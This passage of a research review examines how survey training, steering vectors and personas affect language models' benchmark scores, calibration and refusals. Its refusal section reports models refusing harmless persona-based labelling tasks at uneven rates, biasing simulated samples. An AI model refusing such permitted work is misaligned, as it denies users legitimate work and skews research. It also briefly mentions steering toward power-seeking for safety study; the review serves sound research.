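In Adilazuarda and colleagues' figures, the instruct model's average fell by 2.6 points and the base model's by 1.5, although they describe the instruct model's result as an improvement. The instruct model's loss was also more consistent. Eight of its ten adapters scored below the original model, compared with six of ten for the base model, whose adapters' scores differed by up to 29 points.

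Some of this spread is probably chance, because Turkish or Bengali values shouldn't affect an answer about chemistry. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained two versions of every adapter, one on survey questions in English and one on questions in the culture's own language. The two American versions should be identical, since both use English, but the base model scored 23.0 with one and 29.6 with the other, and the instruct model scored 42.8 and 49.2. Unless the two datasets differed in some way the study doesn't describe, repeating the same training can change the score by more than six points, over twice the average loss.

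The scores also depended on how Adilazuarda and colleagues read the models' answers. The scores above come from answers the models wrote out. When the researchers used token probabilities instead, the base model's Bengali adapter went from the best of the ten to the worst, scoring 22.5 while the other nine scored between 28.4 and 32.5. An adapter that had added or destroyed knowledge should do well or badly by both methods.

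Often, a culture's own adapter wasn't the best one for it, either. On a second task, mostly judging whether texts are offensive, Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every adapter on every culture's texts. They divided the score of each culture's own adapter by the best score any adapter achieved on the same texts, then averaged the ten ratios. The average would be 1 if every culture's own adapter were the best for it, but for the instruct model it was 0.76. That model's Spanish adapter was the best for eight of the ten cultures, and on Arabic texts the Arabic adapter scored less than half as high as the Spanish one. This is only a rough test of cultural values, since some of the texts are about spam, but the results give little sign that the loss on MMLU came with a better grasp of each culture.

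### Extra cultural data and invalid answers

Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained adapters on Wikipedia articles about each culture and on examples of social norms from NormAd. The table gives the average MMLU scores of three instruct models.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia only | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
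| Norms only | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
| Survey and norms | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

With all three kinds of data, Llama scored seven points higher than it had before any of this training. Articles about German or Korean culture can't have taught it much mathematics, especially as training on the articles alone cut its score to 26.3. The study gives no MMLU scores for the original Gemma and Qwen models, so it is unclear whether survey training harmed them.

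The scoring method explains some of these results. The software looked for a letter after the label "Answer" and recorded an "A" if it found none. The survey examples used the same label, and all the models' MMLU answers were valid after survey training, whether alone or combined with other data. The norm examples lacked the label, and after training on them alone, 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid, compared with 10% of Qwen's. These norms-only figures may be too high, because the table labels them "purposely inflated" without explaining why.

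If a model always answers "A" and each of the four letters is correct equally often, its precision for A is 25% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 40. The other three letters score 0, so the average F1 is 10. Gemma's score of 8.1 is close to this, so it provides almost no information about Gemma's knowledge.

Invalid answers can't explain the instruct model's loss from survey training, because it gave none before or after. But its low starting score suggests that the test failed to measure much of what the model knew even before training. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured an accuracy of 65.0% for the same model without steering. The starting score here is F1 rather than accuracy, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap. A model that scores so far below its ability can gain points just by learning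 to take the test.

### Training on opinions and on a game show

Jo trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the distributions of the American public's answers to OpinionQA. On questions left out of training, the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But the model also became less accurate on MMLU. Jo gives results for 15 of the 57 subjects, chosen at random. Accuracy fell on almost all of them, and the entropy of the model's answers rose on most. Jo reports no overall score, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

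Jo hypothesizes that training on answer letters disrupted how the model handles letters in general. The rise in entropy fits this, but higher entropy doesn't by itself lower accuracy. Jo counted the letter with the highest score as the model's answer, and shrinking the gaps between scores doesn't change which one is highest. Suppose the right answer, A, has a score of 2.0 and B has 1.6. Halving both leaves A ahead, at 1.0 to 0.8. The answer changes only if training puts another letter's score above A's, for example by adding 0.5 to B because B is a common answer in surveys. The model would then choose B, even if training hadn't reduced its knowledge of the subject.

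A single temperature, fitted to the survey data and applied to every question, reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training. This reduction is over half of the one from fine-tuning. Changing the temperature can't change which answer the model ranks highest, so a developer who mainly wants to make a model's stated opinions less extreme could get much of the benefit without lowering MMLU accuracy.

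Jo also sampled 100 responses to each of eight open-ended prompts, including requests for the capital of France, an explanation of the scientific method and a joke. The responses did not noticeably change after OpinionQA training. Eight prompts are too few to rule out a loss of knowledge, but the results suggest that the damage mostly affected multiple-choice answers.

In a second experiment, Jo trained the same model on about 870 questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. When asked to name something people read besides books, for instance, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. The training questions came without answer options. In contrast to the first experiment, the model's MMLU accuracy rose and its entropy fell in the subjects shown. But it now broke off about a third of its stories early and consistently left the punchlines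 off its jokes, probably because training on very short answers had taught it to stop sooner.

Jo suggests that MMLU accuracy rose because *Family Feud* involves general knowledge. But facts about what people read are unlikely to help with law or mathematics, and practice at giving one short, direct answer could also have raised the score. A developer who tested this model only on MMLU would have seen an improvement and missed the damage to its writing.

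### Value training and steering vectors

Yang and colleagues compared how fine-tuning and activation steering affect accuracy on MMLU. They steered three models toward each of Schwartz's ten values and averaged the accuracy over the ten. The fine-tuning dataset was built around those values, not survey answers. The table shows the change in average accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
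|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 65.7% | 49.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Steering vector, set strength | −0.7 | +0.7 | −6.9 |
| Steering vector, strength set per prompt (ConVA) | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Edited neurons (NeVA) | −1.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered every model's score by 2.0 to 2.7 points, similar to the loss from survey training in Adilazuarda and colleagues' instruct model. The basic steering vector had little effect on the Llama models but lowered Qwen's score more than any other method did. One likely reason is steering strength, which Yang and colleagues chose separately for each model and value. They used a higher strength on Qwen than on Llama-3-8B for six of the ten values (0.30 versus 0.11 for conformity, for example) and the same strength for the other four, though strengths aren't strictly comparable between models. Yang and colleagues'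 conclusion that steering largely preserves general ability doesn't hold for the basic vector on Qwen.

Steering can also cause losses that appear on other tests but not on MMLU. Li and Kasneci steered three models toward and away from three traits, including power-seeking and self-awareness. Researchers study these traits for AI safety, not for surveys, but they build the vectors in basically the same way. The steered models were tested on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems with written solutions) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions without answer options). Each cell in the table gives the change in points from steering toward self-awareness, followed by the change from steering away from it.

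| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −1.8, −4.5 | +0.1, −1.5 | −0.8, +0.1 |
| GSM8K | −5.9, −3.3 | −0.3, −3.7 | −1.7, −3.0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0, −2.6 | 0.0, −5.7 | +1.1, −9.5 |

Steering Qwen2.5-14B away from self-awareness barely changed its MMLU score but lowered its TriviaQA score by 9.5 points. The most consistent loss was in Llama's GSM8K accuracy, which fell by 3.3 to 6.8 points for all three traits in both directions. Written solutions may be especially vulnerable because the software adds the vector at every token, and a mistake in one step can cause errors in later ones. Fine-tuning on opinions doesn't necessarily have this effect, since Graham and colleagues' ideological training left GSM8K performance unchanged.

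In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MMLU and TriviaQA and called the changes from steering minimal, but some of the changes they report on MMLU are large. Llama-2-7B lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points with every vector, in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B gained as much as 12.3 points in one condition and lost 3.2 in another. They measured Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy without steering at only 46.1%, while Yang and colleagues and Li and Kasneci both measured about 73% for the same model.

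Adding a fixed vector can't teach a model law or chemistry, so Qwen probably gained because steering made it better at giving its answer in the form the test expected. The method of building the vectors may have contributed, because Li and colleagues recorded the activations at answer letters, which could make the vectors more likely to disturb the choice of a letter in other multiple-choice tests.

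TriviaQA scores changed by no more than 3.7 points, which seems to support this. But the Qwen models' scores are weak evidence that their knowledge was intact, because the vectors may not have affected their answers in this test at all. Each of the four Qwen models scored the same, to one decimal place, with every vector as without one. Li and Kasneci found a loss of 9.5 points with the same 14-billion-parameter model, the same trait and a lower nominal strength.

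### Reasoning under personas

Prompts can also change how well a model uses what it knows. A persona can lower accuracy even when it describes someone who should be good at the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models with 12 personas, eight of which were experts in fields such as mathematics and coding. Personas lowered accuracy on MMLU. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates written answers from 1 to 10, expert personas lowered scores by 0.65 points for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

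Demographic personas had less effect in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on identifying hate speech. Even with the best-performing combinations of race, age and gender, accuracy was within 1.5 points of the same model's accuracy without a persona. But identifying hate speech doesn't take many steps of reasoning, and personas could have a larger effect on longer problems. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) cites earlier work in which role-playing prompts weakened reasoning on some datasets, and other work that found no significant effect.

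Personas can also make a model reject false claims less firmly. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), models rated their agreement with conspiracy statements on a scale where 3 was neutral. Adding a person's demographic details to the prompt moved the answers toward 3, which raised average agreement because the models had strongly disagreed with many of the statements at first. That shift may be suitable in a simulation, but not in an assistant that always uses the persona.

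Describing the user can affect accuracy as much as describing the model. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, with and without a description of the person asking. Descriptions unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, they reduced accuracy by up to 55% of its original value, enough to take a model from 80% to 36%. Descriptions that fitted the topic raised accuracy on the same questions for almost all the models. If a company adds a profile of the local population to every conversation, most users' questions will probably be unrelated to that profile.

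A lower score can also mean that the model is following its persona. A model told to answer as someone who left school at 14 should get some exam questions wrong. Training a model on the public's opinions could have a similar effect if the model also starts to answer factual questions as the public would.

### Three explanations for the losses

Steering may lower scores by making facts harder for the model to retrieve while the adapter or steering vector is on, even though the original weights remain intact. If so, the model should do worse however the question is asked. The losses on TriviaQA and GSM8K under steering fit this explanation, because neither test uses answer letters.

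The evidence that models lose knowledge is much weaker for survey training. Jo saw no change in open-ended answers, and Llama's MMLU score rose above its starting level when Adilazuarda and colleagues added cultural texts to the survey data. If survey training had made knowledge of biology and mathematics inaccessible, an article about Greek culture probably would not have restored it.

Another explanation is that steering disturbs the way a model gives its answer. This fits more of the results from survey training, including the Bengali adapter's fall from first to last place when the researchers read the answers differently, and it explains how scores can rise without any new knowledge. The disturbance probably involves more than confusion about letters, because the survey questions in Adilazuarda and colleagues' examples have numbered options, so their adapters had less opportunity than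 Jo's model to learn habits about A, B, C and D. Survey training may instead change how a model chooses from any list of options.

The third explanation is that researchers overtrain on too little data. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters for six passes over each culture's data, while SubPOP used rank-8 adapters. Jo had only about 1,050 training questions and allowed up to 50 passes through them. Jo kept the version of the model that did best on separate opinion questions, but this protects the match with the public, not performance on MMLU. Overtraining would explain why adapters differed so much for no apparent reason, and why more varied data helped Llama and Gemma. None of these studies varied the amount of training while keeping the data the same, so this explanation is largely untested.

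These explanations can overlap, since overtraining may disrupt a model's answer format. On current evidence, a disrupted format is the most likely reason MMLU scores fall after survey training. It doesn't explain why steering vectors worsen performance on open questions. Steering vectors probably interfere with the model's activations more generally. Overtraining can't explain the effects of steering vectors or personas, because neither method involves training the model.

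### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test the explanations for survey training by training three sets of adapters from the same model, with the same number of steps, learning rate and rank:

1. The first set learns the population's real answer distributions, with lettered options.
2. The second learns the same distributions after the researchers shuffle them among questions with the same number of options.
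3. The third learns the real distributions, but the model answers in words instead of letters.

Shuffling keeps the format and the overall popularity of each letter but breaks the link between a question and the public's opinion on it. Each set should include several adapters trained with different random seeds, because scores in Adilazuarda and colleagues' study differed by more than six points between apparently identical training runs. The researchers would then test every adapter on MMLU with lettered options, on the same questions without options, and on GSM8K.

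| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real answers do more damage than shuffled ones | The content of the opinions, for example because the model has learned to answer as the public would |
| Real and shuffled answers do equal damage, but only on lettered questions, and training with words avoids it | A disturbed answer format |
| All three sets do equal damage on every test | Too much training, if fewer steps or more questions reduce the loss |

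Shuffled answers are harder to learn because the model has to memorize them one by one, so the same number of steps could change the adapter more. The researchers should therefore also measure how much each adapter changes the weights, and compare adapters that change them by similar amounts.

A quicker check works on existing adapters. The researcher asks each MMLU question four times, moving the options so that each answer appears once under every letter, and averages the scores for each answer. If survey training has added 0.5 to the score for B, every answer receives that bonus once and it cancels out. If accuracy returns to its original level, the model had learned a preference for certain letters. Any remaining loss has another cause.

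## Effects on calibration

Steering can change how confident a model is in its factual answers, even when the answers stay the same. This matters when people or software use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts a model's answers into bands by confidence, usually ten bands of equal width. In each band, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

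ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, and each band holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't mean that a model is accurate or that its confidence is informative. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model guessing at random on four-option questions, with 25% confidence every time, has an ECE of zero. Or suppose two models each get 130 of 200 questions right. One is 65% confident in every answer. The other is 90% confident in 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 40% confident in the rest, of which 40 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second model's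 confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

Researchers often also report the Brier score because it distinguishes these two models. The score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.23 while the second scores 0.17. The Brier score can't replace the ECE because it also improves when a model gets more answers right.

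Expected calibration error (ECE) values from different studies are often not comparable. Some researchers use only the probability of the chosen answer, while others use the probabilities of all the options. Free-text answers need another definition of confidence.

### Overconfidence after post-training

Post-training usually makes models overconfident, so most assistants are already overconfident before anyone steers them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of five models on 22,267 general-knowledge questions without answer options. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Confident errors are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Each cell in the table gives the base model's result, then the post-trained model's.

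| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35. Asking again often doesn't expose them. When Huang and colleagues sampled the answer ten more times, 68% of the post-trained models' confident errors came back unchanged.

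Some of the rise in ECE comes from lower accuracy. If the post-trained Mistral-Nemo was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 74%. The base model's average confidence was within two points of 58%, so confidence rose by about 16 points while accuracy fell by 10.

Overconfidence also appears when post-training improves accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, using the probabilities of all four answer letters. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

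These figures come from prompts without a chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Adding the template raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the changed weights matter more than the template, but their counts of confident errors don't consistently support this. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 after post-training without the template, and 637 with it. The two studies may differ because a template that raises confidence in many wrong answers from 90% to 96% adds many confident errors but hardly changes ECE. Developers should measure calibration with the template their users will get.

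### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, described in the section on preference training, in which a model trained on people's choices gives the preferred response far more probability than the share of people who preferred it. They argue that the same effect occurs on exam questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one of the four letters, whether or not it is the right one.

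The best evidence for this explanation comes from Slocum and colleagues, whose method weakens the collapse by giving more weight to varied responses. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ordinary DPO made a model's calibration worse than it was before preference training, while their method improved it, with similar accuracy. Both versions learned from the same preferences, so the collapse is a likely cause of the difference.

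Like preference training, supervised fine-tuning can make a model overconfident, especially when the training data contains examples it already gets right. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained Llama3-8B on science questions, varying the share that it could already answer. When the training questions were ones it could already answer, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Calibration also got worse on tests from outside the training data. The training target gives the right answer a probability of 100%, so raising that probability keeps reducing the loss long after the model has learned to choose that answer.

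### What steering toward a population is likely to add

No published study appears to have measured expected calibration error on factual questions before and after training a model on a population's survey answers. The effects described here are therefore inferred from related experiments.

One-sided training should make a model more confident. If the target is always the group's most common answer, or always one side of a value, the model soon learns which option to choose, and further training only increases that option's probability. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with known answers. But their training questions were factual, so it remains untested whether confidence learned on opinions spreads to facts as easily.

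Training on full distributions should have the opposite effect, because the model learns to divide its probability among several options. Whether this improves calibration depends on how confident the model was before training. Suppose a model answers 75% of factual questions correctly, has the same confidence in every answer, and keeps the same answers after training. The table shows the ECE if one-sided training raises its confidence by 10 points and distribution training lowers it by 15.

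| Starting confidence | Before training | After one-sided training | After distribution training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (overconfident) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 75% (well calibrated) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The same training might therefore improve an assistant's calibration but make a base model underconfident. Most of the SubPOP experiments started from base models.

There is some evidence that models trained to spread probability across many answers also do so on new tasks. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions ("calibration" here means matching a requested distribution). The models also gave more varied answers to open-ended requests for something random, with 10 to 100 times as many plausible first tokens. This may not extend to exam questions, which don't call for variety as those requests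 do.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) provides a closer parallel to the harm, using adapters trained on Arabic. In models it describes as well calibrated, training spread probability more widely without moving it toward the right answers, and accuracy barely improved. Jo's model also became less certain on MMLU after training on opinions, and its accuracy fell. We can't tell whether its ECE rose or fell without its average confidence before and after training.

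The closest direct measurement comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained base models on more than 40 sources of varied answers, including opinions, ratings and random draws. They then showed each model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict others. The expected calibration error (ECE) measured the gap between the model's confidence and how often its predictions were right.

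| Model | Base | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

Training on varied human answers can keep a model well calibrated when the task is to predict a person's opinion. The Spectrum Tuning models started from well-calibrated base versions, so these results don't show that the method can correct an assistant's overconfidence. Disagreement between people also makes the answer uncertain in this task, whereas on a factual question it may have nothing to do with the answer.

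Overconfidence is particularly severe on local facts, which users of a country-specific assistant are likely to ask about. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on culture-specific factual questions in several languages. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Reported ECE ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5.2 to 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. Making these models less confident could help, but a country's opinion data doesn't show which local facts a model has wrong.

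### Disagreement among people and uncertainty about facts

A 50/50 prediction can describe a divided public or people who are each undecided. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Van Gogh painting of a river at night. In one population, half the viewers feel content and half feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A model should predict 50/50 in both cases. Predicting one viewer's answer better would require information about whose perspective applies in the first case and more evidence in the second.

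A factual question has one right answer, whatever people think. Suppose 70% of the public knows that air is mostly nitrogen and 30% thinks it is mostly oxygen. A model that simulates the public should give nitrogen a probability of 70% and oxygen 30%, but an assistant with good evidence for nitrogen should be almost certain of it. An assistant that had learned to report the public's shares would be underconfident here, and confidently wrong on questions where most of the public is mistaken.

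A model could confuse the two because both appear as probabilities for lettered options. The training loss depends only on how often people chose each option, so, as Li and colleagues explain, the model gets the same signal whether people disagree or are individually unsure. The only clues, such as the subject of the question or the name of a group, are in the prompt. SubPOP's prompts name a group, but a developer who omits the group to change the model's default opinions removes that clue.

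Research on labeling sometimes encourages readers to confuse disagreement with uncertainty. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models should learn the full distribution of human labels, and treats disagreement as uncertainty that the model should share. This is reasonable when people disagree because an item is hard to read. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people which digits they could see in images, many of them ambiguous. Small image classifiers trained on the distributions of these answers did better on the difficult images than classifiers trained on majority labels. The researchers measured "calibration" mainly by KL divergence from the human answers, because they consider ECE unsuitable where people disagree. An ambiguous digit gives both people and models a reason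 to be unsure, but people who disagree about taxes may each be certain of their answer, so their disagreement is little evidence of how hard a factual question is.

Li and colleagues try to separate the sources of uncertainty by training a model to list the beliefs people might hold, estimate how common each one is, and predict how people with that belief would answer. Combining these predictions gives the overall distribution of answers. On OpinionQA, the method reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers to 0.020 for a four-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.035 for the best alternative. The list of beliefs would let a user see whether the model predicts a divided public or undecided individuals. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the method also protects the model's confidence on factual questions.

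### Temperature scaling

The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, in which the developer uses questions with known answers to choose the single temperature that best matches confidence to accuracy. This takes little data and no retraining. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), temperature scaling reduced a DeepSeek chat model's expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions from 0.266 to 0.018. A method that used the base model as a guide instead of correct answers reached 0.017.

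A single temperature can't correct every error, however. In the first example, the model was 90% confident in answers that were right 70% of the time, and 60% confident in answers that were right 60% of the time. If these are two-option questions, a temperature of 2.6 lowers 90% to the correct 70%, but it also lowers 60% to 54%. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.03, but the model is now underconfident in the second group of answers.

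Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong answer, and with two answer options, it can't change how questions rank by the model's confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that fitted temperatures, mostly between 5 and 10, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by lowering confidence on all questions alike. This brought average confidence closer to average accuracy but didn't make confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

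A steered model may also need different temperatures for its opinions and its factual answers. If survey training has produced a correct 60/40 split on an opinion question, the temperature of 2.6 that corrects the model's factual confidence turns the split into 54/46. The developer could use two temperatures, but the software would then have to classify every question as opinion or fact.

### Further training to restore calibration

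Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains an overconfident model on exam questions with their correct answers. This mostly lowers the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Across several models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, with no loss of performance.

Training too long in pursuit of higher accuracy can make the model overconfident again. Xiao and colleagues argue that a perfectly calibrated model can only reach a certain accuracy, and that beyond it accuracy and calibration conflict. For models past that limit, they add a second loss. They sort the training questions into bands by confidence, measure the accuracy in each band, train the model's confidence toward that accuracy, and repeat the process.

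The warning about overtraining fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training a model on answers it already knows inflates its confidence. Their own remedy penalizes overconfidence only on examples the model has already mastered, which it identifies by their low loss. This reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Either method could correct a steered model's factual confidence, but the added training might also weaken its match with the target population, so the developer would have to measure both again.

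Fine-tuning without such a correction has less predictable effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of models, tasks and confidence measures, and found that fine-tuning made confidence a worse guide to answer quality in 112 cases and a better one in 104. The study measured how well confidence ranked answers by quality, which ECE doesn't capture. So a developer can't assume that confidence scores that worked before steering will still work afterward.

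Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence as a number. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each training question and measured consistency as how often the most common answer appeared. They used the accuracy of answers with similar consistency to convert this measure into a confidence score, then trained the model to give that score with its answer. For GPT-4.1 mini on school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and the chance that a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one rose from 53% to 76%. Accuracy hardly changed. The improvements were smaller on medical and legal questions, and they didn't reliably carry over to choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly.

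Asking an untrained assistant for its confidence works much less well. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six assistants for a percentage, ECE on MMLU ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Presenting the answer as the user's instead of the assistant's lowered ECE by an average of 0.18, because the models were more confident in answers attributed to themselves.

Stated confidence could be especially useful in a steered model because the letter probabilities could match the share of the public choosing each answer on opinion questions, while the model separately states the chance that a factual answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues didn't train on opinions, so a developer would still need to check that stated confidence stays accurate after survey training.

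## Effects on refusals and harmful output

Steering can make a model refuse harmless requests or carry out harmful ones. Researchers have to test for each failure separately, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. For example, a model that refused every request would never carry out a harmful one, but it would also refuse all the harmless ones.

### False refusals under personas

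Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how often personas lead models to refuse harmless requests. They gave 16 open-weight models three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a text is polite, and whether it is offensive. The prompts asked how a member of one of 15 groups, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, would label the text. This is close to what a pollster asks a simulated respondent.

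With a persona in the prompt, the models refused to judge offensiveness 14.68% of the time, politeness 5.64%, and the logical relation between sentences 1.37%. Most of the offensiveness refusals came from two old models, Llama-2-7B, which refused 77% of the time, and Llama-2-13B, which refused 87%. The other 14 models averaged about 5%. The table shows five models that refused the offensiveness task more often with a persona than without one.

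| Model | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Most of Llama-2-13B's refusals were unrelated to the persona, whereas the Qwen and Gemma models in the table refused almost only when the prompt contained a persona. Later Llama and Qwen models almost never refused, but Gemma-2 refused more than the first Gemma. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona.

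Refusal rates also varied by persona group. Averaged over all models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% for Black personas, 12.3% for White personas, about 8% for Muslim and transgender personas, and between 4% and 5% for women, men, atheists and able-bodied people.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) offers a general explanation for false refusals. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusing with the harmless wording in those requests as well as the harmful wording. If racist requests in the training data often contain the words "Black" and "White", either word could make a refusal more likely. This would explain why White personas had the second-highest refusal rate, which bias against minorities does not easily explain.

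The way Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted refusals may exaggerate the effect of personas. Their software looked for phrases that typically open a refusal, including "No" followed by a comma. But many of the persona prompts began with a question such as "Would a Muslim person classify the following text as...", and "No, ..." can be an ordinary answer to that question. The prompts without a persona told the model to classify the text.

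Nearly all the refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B came from the one-third of prompts that let the model answer freely. The two models almost never refused when the prompt told them to answer only with a label. Asking for only a label is therefore an easy precaution against refusals in simulated surveys.

### How uneven refusals bias a simulated population

If a model refuses to answer as some respondents, the remaining ones no longer represent the population. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2026), Sharma, Mampally and colleagues wrote 627 personas of American women who had had abortions, matching the demographic shares of a real sample, and asked six models to complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma as each woman. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.3%, 10.2% and 8.8% of the personas in three runs, and refused 107 of them (17.1%) at least once. The other five models never refused.

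The table shows what would happen to the sample if a researcher removed every persona that the model had refused at least once.

| Group | Refused at least once | Share of all personas | Share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.1% | 39.2% | 43.5% |
| Black | 17.6% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| "Other" race or ethnicity | 75.0% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Less than high school | 61.2% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| Some college | 4.2% | 52.6% | 60.8% |
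| Very religious | 42.6% | 19.5% | 13.5% |
| Aged 15 to 18 | 60.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% |

The sample would become whiter and better educated, with fewer very religious women and fewer women under 19. A group's share of the sample changes when its refusal rate differs from everyone else's. Black women would keep almost the same share because their refusal rate is close to the average, even though the model refused them twice as often as White women.

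The error in an overall result is the share of refusals multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who didn't:

error = r × (average of those who answered − average of those who refused).

Suppose 45% of the personas that answered agree with a statement, and 75% of the refused ones would have agreed. If the share refused is r = 0.171, the survey underestimates agreement by 0.171 × (75 − 45), or about 5 points. Refusals affect small groups more. Only 10 of the 40 personas in the "Other" category would remain, too few to say much about that group.

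Survey researchers usually correct for missing respondents by giving more weight to similar people who answered. Here, each of the 10 remaining "Other" personas would count four times. This restores the group's share, but it assumes that the 30 missing personas would have answered like those 10. Researchers can also ask a model again. The model answered in at least one run for 90 of the 107 personas, so Sharma and colleagues averaged the runs that worked and lost only 17 personas.

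Reading the probabilities of the answer letters ensures that no answers are missing, but it can hide a problem from a developer whose users will see the written answers.

### Training on value profiles

The most detailed study of harmful output after value training is *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025). They trained 154 copies of Llama-2-7B, each toward a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. Fourteen profiles were artificial extremes, in which one value or one group of related values mattered a great deal and the rest not at all. The other 140 came from the ten European Social Survey respondents closest to each extreme, so they don't represent a cross-section of Europeans.

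Each model first learned to write arguments that matched its target profile on social issues, then to state how much it agreed with statements about values. On a values questionnaire, the trained models came closer to their target profiles than a model that only had the profile in its prompt.

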